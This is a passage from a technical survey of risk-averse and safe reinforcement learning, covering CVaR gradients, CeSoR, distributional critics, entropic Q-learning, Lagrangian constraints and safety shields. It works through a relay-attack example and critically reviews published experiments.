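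In the relay example, suppose each episode is one frame and the agent uses the relay with probability $p = 0.5$. A typical batch of 200 contains 100 frames on the own link, 95 clean relay frames and 5 attacks. At $\alpha = 10\%$ the worst twenty are the 5 attacks and 15 own-link frames, so the threshold is 6. Each attack has weight −46 and each own-link frame has weight zero. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p = 2$, so the estimated slope is $5 \times (-46) \times 2 / 20 = -23$. This matches the slope of the exact CVaR of the mixed policy, $6 - 23p$, so the update correctly reduces use of the relay.

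### Wasted data and vanishing gradients

Only 5 of those 200 episodes affected the step. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that $\alpha$ is often between 1% and 5%, so the method discards 95% to 99% of its data. By their analysis, this cuts sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\alpha$ compared with a method that maximises the average.

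The discarding does the most harm when the hazard is also rare. If attacks hit the relay in 1% of frames, its CVaR at 10% is 5, slightly below the own link's 6. A batch of 100 relay frames with one attack gives an estimate of exactly 5, but a batch with no attacks gives 10, which makes the relay look better than the own link. The probability that a batch has no attacks is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. It takes 299 frames to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

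The gradient can also vanish. Suppose the agent uses the relay in 90% of frames, attacks again hit 5% of relay frames, and the aim is CVaR at 1%. Attacks then affect 4.5% of all frames, so the worst 1% of a large batch consists entirely of attacked frames. The threshold is −40, every kept frame has weight zero, and the policy does not change, even though switching entirely to the agent's own link would raise CVaR from −40 to 6. With 400 frames per batch, the agent gets a usable signal only if three or fewer contain an attack, which happens in about one batch in 76,000 and even less often with larger batches.

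Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst share $\beta$ of returns are all equal and $\beta > \alpha$, the method escapes within $n$ training steps with probability at most $n e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$, where $N$ is the batch size. For $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 25\%$ and $N = 400$, this bound is less than one in ten million over a million steps. Earlier analyses often overlooked the problem because they assumed continuous rewards, which rule out exact ties.

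The method can trap an agent even when there are no such ties. In the relay example at $\alpha = 10\%$, if the agent uses the relay in more than about 95% of frames, own-link frames are so few that the threshold is 10 instead of 6. An own-link frame then falls short of the threshold by 4, while a relay frame, with a 5% chance of falling short by 50, does so by only 2.5 on average. The gradient therefore pushes the agent further towards the relay, and CVaR ends up at −15. An agent that starts from a policy trained to maximize the average begins in this position.

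### The guarded maze

In 2022 Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze to demonstrate the vanishing gradient. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The agent observes its own location but not whether the guard is there. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent loses on the long path's extra steps, so the short path has the higher mean return but the long path has the higher CVaR at 5%.

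The standard CVaR method learned neither route. Each training step sampled 400 episodes but learned from only the worst 20. Early in training, up to half of the episodes in a batch took the long route, but none of them was ever among the worst 20. After about ten steps, the agent reached neither guard nor target in any of the worst episodes in most batches. These episodes all returned −32, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. The final policy's mean return and CVaR were both −32.

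The CeSoR algorithm combined two remedies. One was to start with the risk level at 100%, where CVaR is the plain mean, and lower it linearly to the target over the first 80% of training. With a target of 5% and 250 steps, the level was 52.5% at step 100 and reached 5% at step 200. While the level was high, the policy also learned from good episodes, and the episodes it used were unlikely to all have the same return.

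CeSoR also oversampled dangerous conditions. After each batch, a separate sampler shifted the guard's frequency and average charge towards their values in the worst episodes. To correct for this, the algorithm weighted each episode by the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability in training. If a simulator raises the relay's attack probability from 5% to 50%, an attacked frame has weight 0.1 and a clean one 1.9. The weighted mean is still 7.5, but 100 relay frames now contain about 50 attacks. In the maze, one fifth of each batch kept the original conditions, which provided an undistorted threshold and let the sampler detect whether the danger had moved elsewhere. Greenberg and colleagues prove that perfect sampling from the tail would multiply the variance of the gradient by $\alpha$ or less, enough to make up for the discarded data, though a real sampler achieves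 only part of this reduction.

CeSoR learned to take the long way, with a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −7. The method that maximises the average took the short way, with a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −63. Neither remedy worked alone. With only oversampling, the agent still did not learn to take the long way. With only the gradual risk level, it settled on the short way while the level was loose and had stopped trying the long way by the time the level was strict. Starting from a policy trained for the average also led to the short way, which is consistent with the relay calculation.

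Greenberg and colleagues credit the oversampling with keeping the agent cautious while the risk level is loose. Oversampling with exact weights cannot have this effect, because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But the experiments kept all weights between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability. In the relay example, this doubles the weight of an attacked frame from 0.1 to 0.2. If a fifth of the batch is drawn without oversampling, attacks then count as about 8.7% of relay frames, which is enough to make the agent's own link better even on average. Part of CeSoR's caution may therefore come from the limit on the weights.

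Two further experiments used more realistic tasks. In a driving simulation, the agent followed an erratic car that had a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop at each of its 20 decisions. At a risk level of 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and it avoided the rare collisions that the average-maximising agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the average-maximising agent even on CVaR. In a server allocation task, sudden peaks of demand came about once in 72 one-hour episodes. CeSoR normally ran five servers and added more when needed, while the standard CVaR method constantly ran eight. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the standard method's and 44% lower than the average-maximising agent's, and its average cost was only 7% higher than that agent's.

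In all three tests the experimenters could control the training conditions, a requirement that Greenberg and colleagues list among the method's limitations. That control isn't available for a hidden component in the field. The transmitter cannot make the relay attack more often, and an opponent has no reason to supply more attacks during training. An engineer can oversample attacks in a simulated relay, but the agent then prepares for the attacks the engineer thought of, at frequencies the engineer guessed. Replaying recorded attacks more often doesn't help much either, since repeating the same five attacks adds no information.

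### Critics that learn the whole distribution

Many methods train a critic alongside the policy. An ordinary critic estimates only the Q-value, whereas a distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of the return for each state and action, usually as $N$ quantiles. The quantile levels are the midpoints of $N$ equal intervals between 0% and 100%, so for $N = 5$ they are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

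To estimate the quantile at level $\tau$, the critic compares its current estimate with a sampled return, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the sample is higher, the critic raises the estimate by a step proportional to $\tau$, and if it is lower, the critic reduces the estimate by a step proportional to $1-\tau$. The two movements balance when a share $\tau$ of samples lies below the estimate. Moghimi and Ku use a smoothed version of this rule, in which the steps shrink as the estimate gets close to the sample.

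The number of quantiles limits which hazards the critic can represent. With five, the lowest level is 10%, and the relay's quantile there is 10 units. The critic therefore represents the relay as always returning 10, which is better than the agent's own link under any risk measure. With twenty quantiles, the lowest level is 2.5%, so one quantile is −40, the other nineteen are 10, and their mean is the correct 7.5. Representing a hazard with a probability of 1% requires at least 50 quantiles and enough data to estimate the lowest one.

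The simplest way to make such an agent cautious is to choose, in every state, the action whose estimated return distribution has the highest CVaR. But that distribution is estimated for an agent that follows the old policy afterwards, so it no longer matches the agent's behaviour once cautious choices change the policy. Applying the same rule during training removes this mismatch, but as Moghimi and Ku explain, the resulting policy may not be optimal for either static or nested CVaR.

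A distributional critic doesn't fix blindness to success either. Greenberg and colleagues trained three agents with distributional critics in the maze. The agent that maximised the average return had a mean of 3 and a CVaR of −73. The agent that applied CVaR only when choosing actions had a mean of −32 and a CVaR of −39. The agent that also applied CVaR in training scored −32 on both, the same as the standard CVaR policy gradient.

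### An actor-critic method for static risk

Moghimi and Ku use a distributional critic for a different purpose: to find the thresholds in a static risk measure. As in the threshold method for CVaR, the agent's state includes the reward so far and the current discount. A spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so it needs several thresholds. They combine them into one function of the total return $x$:

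$$\tilde h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\Big(q_i + \tfrac{1}{\hat\tau_i}\min(x-q_i,\,0)\Big), \qquad w_i = \hat\tau_i\big(\phi(\tau_{i-1})-\phi(\tau_i)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the quantile of the episode's return at the midpoint level $\hat\tau_i$, $\phi$ is the weighting of the spectral measure, and $\tau_i = i/N$. The algorithm alternates between computing $\tilde h$ from the critic's quantiles for the initial state and training the policy (the actor) to maximise the expected value of $\tilde h$. Computing $\tilde h$ is a direct calculation, so the algorithm doesn't need an outer search over thresholds.

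They prove that one version of the policy training converges to the best policy for a fixed $\tilde h$ when the problem has a finite horizon and finitely many states, actions and possible rewards. They also prove that the alternation never lowers the true objective and that the objective's gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero.

These results do not guarantee the best policy overall. Suppose the relay agent starts on the relay and maximises CVaR at 10%. Its threshold is 10, and as in the trap described above, the best policy for that threshold is to stay on the relay, which leaves the threshold at 10. The objective never falls, as the theorem guarantees, but it stays at −15, while switching to the agent's own link would give 6. An outer search that tried a threshold of 6 would find the better route.

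Moghimi and Ku tested their static method on trading, investment and medical treatment. In a simulated market whose price tends to return to its long-run mean, they compared it at CVaR 20% with an algorithm that applies CVaR afresh at each step. The two reached similar CVaR, but the static method had a higher average return. To rule out other differences between the algorithms, they then trained the same algorithm with an exponential spectral measure, applied either statically or at each step. When the measure was strict, applying it at each step again produced more conservative policies with lower average returns.

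The investment test was offline, so the agent learned only from a fixed set of recorded decisions. It divided money between a US share fund, a gold fund and cash. The researchers trained it on the first 80% of twenty years of prices and tested it on the rest. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert policy that generated the records scores 100. The last column shows the largest fall from a peak.

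| Objective or rule | Mean score | CVaR at 20% | Largest fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 100.0 | 0.8 | 24.3% |
| 40% mean, 60% CVaR | 94.3 | 11.7 | 21.2% |
| 20% mean, 80% CVaR | 84.5 | 30.7 | 15.3% |
| CVaR only | 87.4 | 33.2 | 24.5% |
| Equal shares, no learning | 89.0 | 40.8 | 3.6% |

Putting more weight on CVaR improved the bad outcomes, but pure CVaR gave inconsistent results. Its CVaR score had a standard deviation of 40.6 between training runs, compared with 15.9 for the 20/80 mixture. Splitting the money equally beat every cautious policy on CVaR and had a higher mean than the two most cautious ones. Moghimi and Ku explain that the learner could not discover the equal split because its training records came from an agent that sought high returns and contained nothing like it. A transmitter trained on logs from an agent that always used the relay would have the same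 difficulty learning to use its own link.

In a simulator of HIV treatment, the agent set the doses of two drugs for 50 periods of 20 days each. The objective gave 40% of the weight to the mean and 60% to CVaR at 10%. Using this objective with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, raised the mean score from 71.7 to 100.3 and the CVaR score from 44.6 to 53.8. The gain in CVaR is modest compared with the spread between the five runs (standard deviations of 5.4 and 10.2). The choice of base algorithm made a bigger difference. Plain TD3 had a better CVaR score than a method that applied the risk-averse objective at each step (30.8), and a far better one than a simpler actor-critic trained with the new objective (16.2).

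### Q-learning with an entropic measure

Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its estimate in proportion to the surprise $z$, the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The estimate settles at the mean because the mean minimises the expected squared error. The entropic measure also minimises an expected loss:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta[X] = \arg\min_y \mathbb{E}[\ell_\beta(X-y)], \qquad \ell_\beta(z) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(e^{-\beta z}-1\big)+z$$

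An agent can therefore learn the measure from single transitions, without a model and without discarding any. In the algorithm of Su and colleagues, which they designed for total rewards without discounting, one step down the slope of this loss gives

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) - \eta\big(e^{-\beta z}-1\big), \qquad z = r + \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For small $\beta$ this is close to ordinary Q-learning with step size $\eta\beta$. Larger values make bad surprises count for more. Suppose the agent's estimate for one frame on the relay is the mean, 7.5, and $\beta$ is 0.05. A clean frame is a surprise of +2.5 and an attack one of −47.5. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate 19 times as far after an attack as after a clean frame, which exactly offsets the attack's rarity. The exponential rule moves it 83 times as far, so the estimate sinks until it settles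 at the entropic value of 1.1. If the data contain no attack, the estimate goes to 10, as with any other method.

Su and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal entropic values. The proof assumes that the states and actions fit in a finite table and that every policy eventually ends the episode. The agent must try each action in each state infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Every next state must also come from fixed transition probabilities. A relay with a hidden inner state or an opponent who adapts breaks this last assumption, because the probabilities for the same visible state and action can then depend on the past.

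The proof also requires the surprise to stay within set limits. If it leaves them, the algorithm sets the value to minus infinity and treats $\beta$ as too large for a finite answer. These limits matter because, without discounting, updating all the values at once is not guaranteed to bring two sets of estimates closer together by a fixed factor, as proofs about Q-learning usually require. Su and colleagues instead use two properties of the update. Higher estimates never produce lower updated values, and adding a constant to all estimates raises the updated values by at most that constant.

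The same transitions can update the values for many settings of $\beta$ at once, so searching over $\beta$ for EVaR needs no extra data. The search comes within a chosen tolerance of the optimum if the smallest $\beta$ is small enough. Su and colleagues cannot guarantee this without a model, so they use a rule of thumb based on the estimated range of returns.

The EVaR version was tested on two small problems, a walk along a cliff and a gambling game. After about 20,000 samples, its values at the 20% level matched those of an exact method that is given the model.

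In a second result from the cliff, the policy learned for the 60% level appears worse, even at that level, than the one learned for the stricter 20% level. Over 48,000 simulated episodes, the 20% policy had a mean return of 1.92 and every return was positive, while the supposedly optimal 60% policy had a mean of −0.074. EVaR never exceeds the mean, so the 60% policy's EVaR is negative at every level. The 20% policy therefore has the higher EVaR at 60%, unless it has disasters too rare to appear in the simulation and severe enough to outweigh its lead. Either the learning had not reached the best policy for 60%, or the simulation measured the learned policy's return wrongly.

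## Constraints and blocked actions

With a risk measure, a designer sets the acceptable harm only indirectly, through a level such as $\alpha$. Stating a limit directly is often easier, such as attacks in at most one frame in a hundred. The agent can learn to respect this limit on average by weighing reward against harm, or a filter can block any action that might break it.

### A price on harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions alongside the reward. As *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) defines the task, the agent maximises its expected return while the expected total of each cost stays below a threshold. With a single cost $c_t$ and a limit $d$, this is

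$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost. Writing $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ for the two expectations, the agent maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

For a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, this is an ordinary task with reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, which any standard algorithm can handle. After each round of training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ in proportion to any cost above the limit. If the cost was under the limit, it lowers $\lambda$, but never below zero.

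Suppose the transmitter in the relay example accepts attacks in at most 1% of frames. If it sends a share $p$ of its frames through the relay, the mean yield is $6 + 1.5p$ and the attack rate is $0.05p$. The relay can therefore carry at most 20% of frames, which gives a mean yield of 6.3. Each frame moved to the relay adds 1.5 units of yield and 0.05 attacks on average, so a penalty of $1.5/0.05 = 30$ units per attack cancels the gain. With this penalty, an attack counts as a loss of 70 instead of 40, and the relay's mean yield falls to 6, the same as that of the transmitter's own link.

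The right price does not determine the agent's policy, however. At a price of 30 the agent is indifferent between the routes, below 30 it always uses the relay, and above 30 it never does. The best policy picks the relay at random with probability 20% in each frame. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal deterministic policy. Here there are only two deterministic policies, and one breaks the limit while the other gives up 0.3 units per frame. Using the relay in every fifth frame would do equally well, but the agent would need a counter in its state, and an opponent could learn the timetable.

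The Lagrangian method works only if the best multiplier $\lambda$ gives the same value as the original problem. When the agent responds to each multiplier with its best policy, $L$ is $7.5 - 0.04\lambda$ for multipliers up to 30 and $6 + 0.01\lambda$ above that. Its minimum is 6.3, which is the best mean under the limit. If random policies were not allowed, the best mean would be 6, and the method would overstate it by 0.3, a difference called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the gap is zero for CMDPs with bounded rewards under Slater's condition, which requires a policy that stays strictly within every limit. Always using the own link is such a policy, because that link is never attacked. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until someone relaxes the limit.

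This method doesn't keep the agent within the limit while it learns. Suppose the penalty per attack starts at zero, each round has 100 frames, and the step size is 10. The agent uses the relay in every round at first, so each round raises the penalty by $10 \times (0.05-0.01) = 0.4$, and the penalty takes 75 rounds to reach 30. By then the agent has had about 375 attacks, where the limit would have allowed 75. After that, a round on the relay raises the penalty by 0.4 and a round on its own link lowers it by 0.1, so the agent uses the relay in one round out of five. The attack rate after the first 75 rounds averages 1%, but in any single round it is either 5% or zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) reports large oscillations in cost-based methods on a simulated navigation task with a cost at each step.

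### What a limit on the average lets through

A limit on average cost does not restrict when harm happens or how much happens at once. With 100-frame episodes, the 1% limit is met if one frame is attacked in every episode, or if every frame is attacked in one episode out of a hundred. If the cost is the number of units lost, a relay has the same average whether it loses 40 in one frame out of a hundred or 4,000 in one frame out of ten thousand. Designers who care about the difference can limit something other than the average.

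A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. For example, the designer may allow at most a 5% chance of any attack during an episode of 100 frames. With $n$ frames on the relay, that chance is $1 - 0.95^n$, so the agent can use the relay for only one frame. This constraint is equivalent to a limit on value at risk, and it also ignores how far the cost exceeds the threshold. Once the first attack has happened, the episode counts as a breach regardless of what follows. If attacks are independent accidents, an agent that maximises reward under this limit would then use the relay for all the remaining frames.

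A CVaR constraint limits the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, so every additional attack in a bad episode counts. A spectral constraint does the same but can give more weight to worse episodes. If $\alpha$ is larger than the share of cases with any harm, a CVaR limit adds nothing to a limit on the average, because the worst share contains all the harm and CVaR is the average divided by $\alpha$. For example, if attacks hit 1% of frames and the cost is 1 in an attacked frame and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at 10% is 0.1. Limiting this CVaR to 0.1 is equivalent to limiting the average cost to 0.01.

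A designer can also set a limit for every step. Using the relay always carries a 5% risk of attack, so a limit of 1% per frame still allows a coin toss that picks the relay 20% of the time, but it rules out the timetable. If the limit applies to the action chosen after the toss, the relay is never allowed.

The table compares these limits for plans that fix the number of relay frames in advance.

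| Limit for an episode of 100 frames | Relay frames allowed | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 750 |
| At most 1 attack on average | 20 | 630 |
| At most 2 attacks on average in the worst 5% of episodes | 7 | 610.5 |
| At most a 5% chance of any attack | 1 | 601.5 |
| At most a 1% chance of attack from any single action | 0 | 600 |

### Risk measures as constraints

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) develops a Lagrangian method for constraints on CVaR and the other optimised certainty equivalents. The objective can be an ordinary mean or another measure from the same family.

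Their measure applies CVaR to the rewards of single steps, not to the return. It considers the reward at a random time in a run, where time $t$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, and averages the worst share $\alpha$ of those rewards. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the measure approaches the worst reward at any time, however late, whereas the discounted return gives late losses little weight. Good frames also cannot cancel bad ones. An agent that always uses the relay scores −15 at the 10% level, the same per frame as with nested CVaR. An agent that uses the relay in 20% of frames scores 1.4, because the worst tenth of its frames is 10% attacks at −40 and 90% own-link frames at 6.

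The reward in this framework depends only on the state and the action, so an attack has to be represented in the state. If a programmer instead enters the relay's mean yield of 7.5 as its reward, the measure will show no risk.

For a constraint with reward $r$ and limit $c$, the method requires CVaR to be at least $c$. With a threshold $z$, as in the earlier definition of CVaR, it replaces the reward with

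$$r'(z) = z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}(z-r)_+$$

and requires the average of $r'$ to be at least $c$. The agent may choose $z$ together with the policy, because the average of $r'$ never exceeds the true CVaR. A poor choice of $z$ can therefore make the limit too strict but never too loose. For a fixed $z$, the problem is an ordinary CMDP with an altered reward.

In the relay example, suppose the transmitter maximises its mean yield subject to a CVaR of at least 1.4 at the 10% level. With $z = 6$, own-link frames and clean relay frames both count as 6, and an attacked frame counts as −454. The average is $6 - 23p$, so the relay may again carry 20% of frames. The multiplier on the CVaR limit is now $1.5/23 \approx 0.065$. An attack lowers $r'$ by 460, so the penalty per attack is again 30.

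The duality argument applies the 2019 result to each fixed $z$. Lee and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds at every threshold in some interval containing the best one. In the relay example, the condition holds for thresholds between 1.4 and about 6.5, and the best threshold is 6. Under this assumption, the Lagrangian problem has exactly the same value as the original one. If a neural network represents the policy, the two values differ by at most an amount proportional to the network's approximation error divided by $1-\gamma$. Lee and colleagues leave open whether full duality holds without such an assumption.

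Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. With $\lambda$ and $z$ fixed, train the policy on the altered reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Run the policy and record what happens.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the policy broke the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Move $z$ a small step in the direction that increases the Lagrangian.

The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly drawn round. The convergence proof guarantees that the algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to $z$ no longer help, up to an error that depends on how well the first step solves its task. This guarantee is loose because the number of rounds in the bound grows with up to the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the tolerance can multiply it by 256. The proof also assumes that the solution changes smoothly with the price, but the relay agent's best policy changes abruptly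 at a single price. Lee and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to restore smoothness in such cases.

Even if the algorithm converges, it can settle on a policy that breaks the limit, because it can get stuck in the same way as the CVaR policy gradient. If it starts with $z = 10$ in the relay example, the agent's own link counts as −30 and the relay averages −15. Both are far below the limit of 1.4, so the Lagrange multiplier rises, but a higher multiplier favors the relay even more. The threshold therefore stays at 10, and the agent keeps using the relay. Lee and colleagues recommend a reasonable initial guess for $z$, which here determines whether the agent ever meets the limit.

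The experiments tested the method on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The inner algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. In the navigation tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it violates a rule, such as touching an obstacle. The table shows averages over the last ten evaluation episodes after 5 to 10 million training steps.

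| Task | Cost, PPO without limits | Cost, with CVaR limit | Reward, PPO without limits | Reward, with CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

According to Lee and colleagues, no other PPO-based method in the benchmark's published results reached exactly zero violations. The limit improved the agent's reward in the Push task but reduced it by almost 90% in the Button task. These tests do not show that a CVaR limit is better than an average one, because the table compares the method with an agent that had no limit. The two kinds of limit are also equivalent in navigation, where the cost is either 0 or 1 and the limit is zero. The evidence for zero violations is also weak. The robot always started from the same state, with only small random noise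 in its actions, and ten episodes without a violation are statistically compatible with violations in about a quarter of episodes.

The walking and swimming tasks test CVaR more directly because the limit applies to the robot's speed, which varies continuously. After training, $z$ matched the speed quantile that marks off the fastest share of steps, as the theory predicts, and the robots moved more cautiously than those trained without a limit. A CVaR limit still allows some steps to exceed it, provided the average speed over the fastest share of steps stays below it.

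Spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm in the 2024 paper on spectral risk, limits the risk of an episode's total cost and adds the cost so far to the state. It maintains a probability distribution over candidate threshold settings, trains policies for them, and shifts the distribution towards the settings whose policies do best, whereas Lee and colleagues move one threshold in small steps. Like the outer search over thresholds described earlier, this can escape the trap. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to the best policy if there are finitely many states, actions and candidate settings, and some policy meets the limits with some margin.

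In experiments with neural networks, which the proof does not cover, the algorithm achieved the highest reward among methods that stayed within the limits. The experiments used four navigation tasks and two walking robots, and each robot had separate limits on balance, body height and step timing. One other method got more reward in navigation but exceeded the limits. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* attributes this to how that method estimated risk. It averaged the risks in individual states, which gave a lower figure than the risk of the whole episode.

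### Blocking an action before it happens

A shield is a filter that stops the agent from taking any action that could lead to a forbidden outcome. The agent learns as usual but chooses only among the remaining actions, so the protection starts with the first episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combined shields with deep reinforcement learning for agents that cannot see the full state.

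Their shield tracks only the belief support, the set of states compatible with everything the agent has done and observed, and ignores the probabilities in the agent's belief. After each action and observation, the new support consists of all states that the action could have reached from the old support and that could have produced the observation. A support is winning if, starting from it, some policy is certain to avoid the forbidden states and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow it is winning. It therefore also blocks an action that leads to a harmless state from which disaster may become unavoidable.

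Suppose the forbidden outcome is any attack, and the relay may be sound or compromised. Before the first frame, the support contains both possibilities, so the shield blocks the relay. Clean frames lower the belief that the relay is compromised, but they do not change the support, because a compromised relay can produce them too. A patient opponent therefore cannot get the relay unblocked by producing clean frames before it attacks. However, the transmitter also never uses a sound relay, and gives up 4 units in every frame where it could have used one.

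A less strict definition of disaster makes the shield more useful. If the transmitter can survive two attacks but not a third, and can count them correctly, the shield allows the relay until the second attack and blocks it from then on. An agent can also unblock actions by gathering information. In one test task, a robot must avoid a faster pursuer it can see only at close range. When the shield blocks the robot's moves, the robot can scan the whole grid, which shrinks the support to the pursuer's actual position.

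Building the shield requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. To guarantee that the agent stays safe and eventually reaches the goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that exist. If the guarantee is only that the agent avoids forbidden states, the model can include extra transitions, as long as it omits no real ones. An engineer who is unsure whether the relay can fail in a particular way should therefore include that failure. Omitting a real attack removes the guarantee, just as an attack with probability zero in the model does not affect CVaR at any level.

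Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six small grid tasks over 5,000 training episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The counts in the table are averages across the tasks for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
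| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The two zeros follow from the proof, because the experimenters gave the shield a correct model. The last two rows are more informative. An agent trained behind a shield did not learn to avoid the blocked actions, because it had never experienced their results. When the probability of blocking fell slowly to zero, the agent learned most of what it needed from a few violations. This is an option only if a few violations are tolerable.

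Shields can also speed up learning. In a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it wandered for about 47 steps and reached the goal, which gave it a reward to learn from. In the pursuit task the benefit was small. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the trained agent improved only slightly. The shield ignored probabilities, so it blocked many actions that would rarely have led to a collision.

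The number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states, so the computation soon becomes too large. A follow-up paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), splits the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a smaller shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, so that an agent cannot leave one part safely and enter a hopeless position in the next. The method produced shields for environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. The guarantee still depends on a correct list of possible transitions.

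Some shields tolerate a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world and builds shields with different thresholds for the probability of ever falling into lava. The tool can also compute a shield against an adversary's worst behaviour. Such a threshold does not necessarily limit the risk over the whole episode. Suppose a shield checks each action separately and assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Using the relay for one frame and the agent's own link afterwards carries a 5% risk of attack, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows it. The shield allows the relay again in each later frame for the same reason, so an agent can use it in all 100 frames, although its chance of at least one attack is then over 99%.

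### Shields that learn from experience

The designer usually lacks a model of a hidden component, but one can be learned from data. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers a simplified model from recorded runs by merging situations that led to similar continuations. This significantly reduced unsafe exploration but did not eliminate it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability from samples and builds a shield that allows for the whole range, so that its guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

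The 2026 method can also handle an unknown set of possible transitions if the designer supplies a minimum probability for any transition that exists. In the relay example, if any possible attack has a probability of at least 1% per frame, then 299 clean frames rule it out with 95% confidence. Without a minimum, no number of clean frames would do so. An engineer may be able to justify such a minimum for accidents, but not for an opponent who can wait before attacking.

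Bethell and colleagues' method, ADVICE, learns to tell safe actions from unsafe ones without a model. During the first 1,000 episodes, the agent explores without protection. ADVICE then labels a state-action pair as unsafe if it led directly to a collision, and as safe if it reached a goal or came at the start of an episode, leaving out all other pairs. A neural network compresses the labelled pairs into a space where those with the same label lie close together and far from those with the other label.

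From then on, ADVICE compares each action the agent proposes with its five nearest neighbours in this space, and by default accepts the action if at least four of them are safe. Otherwise it checks a grid of alternatives and picks the one with the highest Q-value among those it classifies as safe. If it finds none, it allows the original action. A shield in the strict sense would never do this, because it blocks actions that lead to a position with no safe action.

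ADVICE is supposed to require more safe neighbours when violations become more frequent and fewer when they become rarer. In practice, the published formula makes ADVICE stricter but hardly ever relaxes it. The required number rises if the violation rate over the last 3 episodes exceeds the rate $\mu$ over the last 25 by more than $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, and falls if the recent rate is below $\mu$ by more than the same amount. Because the recent rate cannot be negative, the number can fall only if $\mu$ is above 50%, whereas a single violation after a long clean period is enough to raise it from four to five.

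Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a collision ends the episode. Between episodes 1,000 and 2,000, it had about half as many violations as the other methods, which included two Lagrangian agents, a table of past accidents and a cautious critic. Even counting the first 1,000 episodes, when it had no protection, ADVICE had fewer total violations than the better Lagrangian agent. It reached goals about as often as the others but earned less reward because it took longer routes around obstacles. Doubling the time limit nearly closed this gap. Starting with a shield trained on a similar task cut violations by more than half over the first 1,000 episodes, although training that shield had already involved collisions in the earlier task.

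This method suits collision avoidance because the robot's sensors show the obstacle, and similar actions near an obstacle have similar results. Hidden components lack this pattern. Suppose ADVICE labels clean relay frames as safe and attacked ones as unsafe. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart when it sends a frame, so the frame's five nearest neighbours are in effect five random relay frames from the past. At least four are safe in about 98% of cases, and even the strictest setting, which requires all five to be safe, would accept the relay 77% of the time. If a compromised relay attacks no frames during the first 1,000 episodes, ADVICE has no unsafe examples to learn from and no basis for blocking it.

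## When the agent does not know whether a hidden part is dangerous

A relay with a clean record may be safe, or it may be dangerous in a way that has not yet appeared. This epistemic uncertainty accumulates over frames differently from bad luck, because luck changes from frame to frame while a dangerous relay usually stays dangerous.

### Why ignorance does not average out

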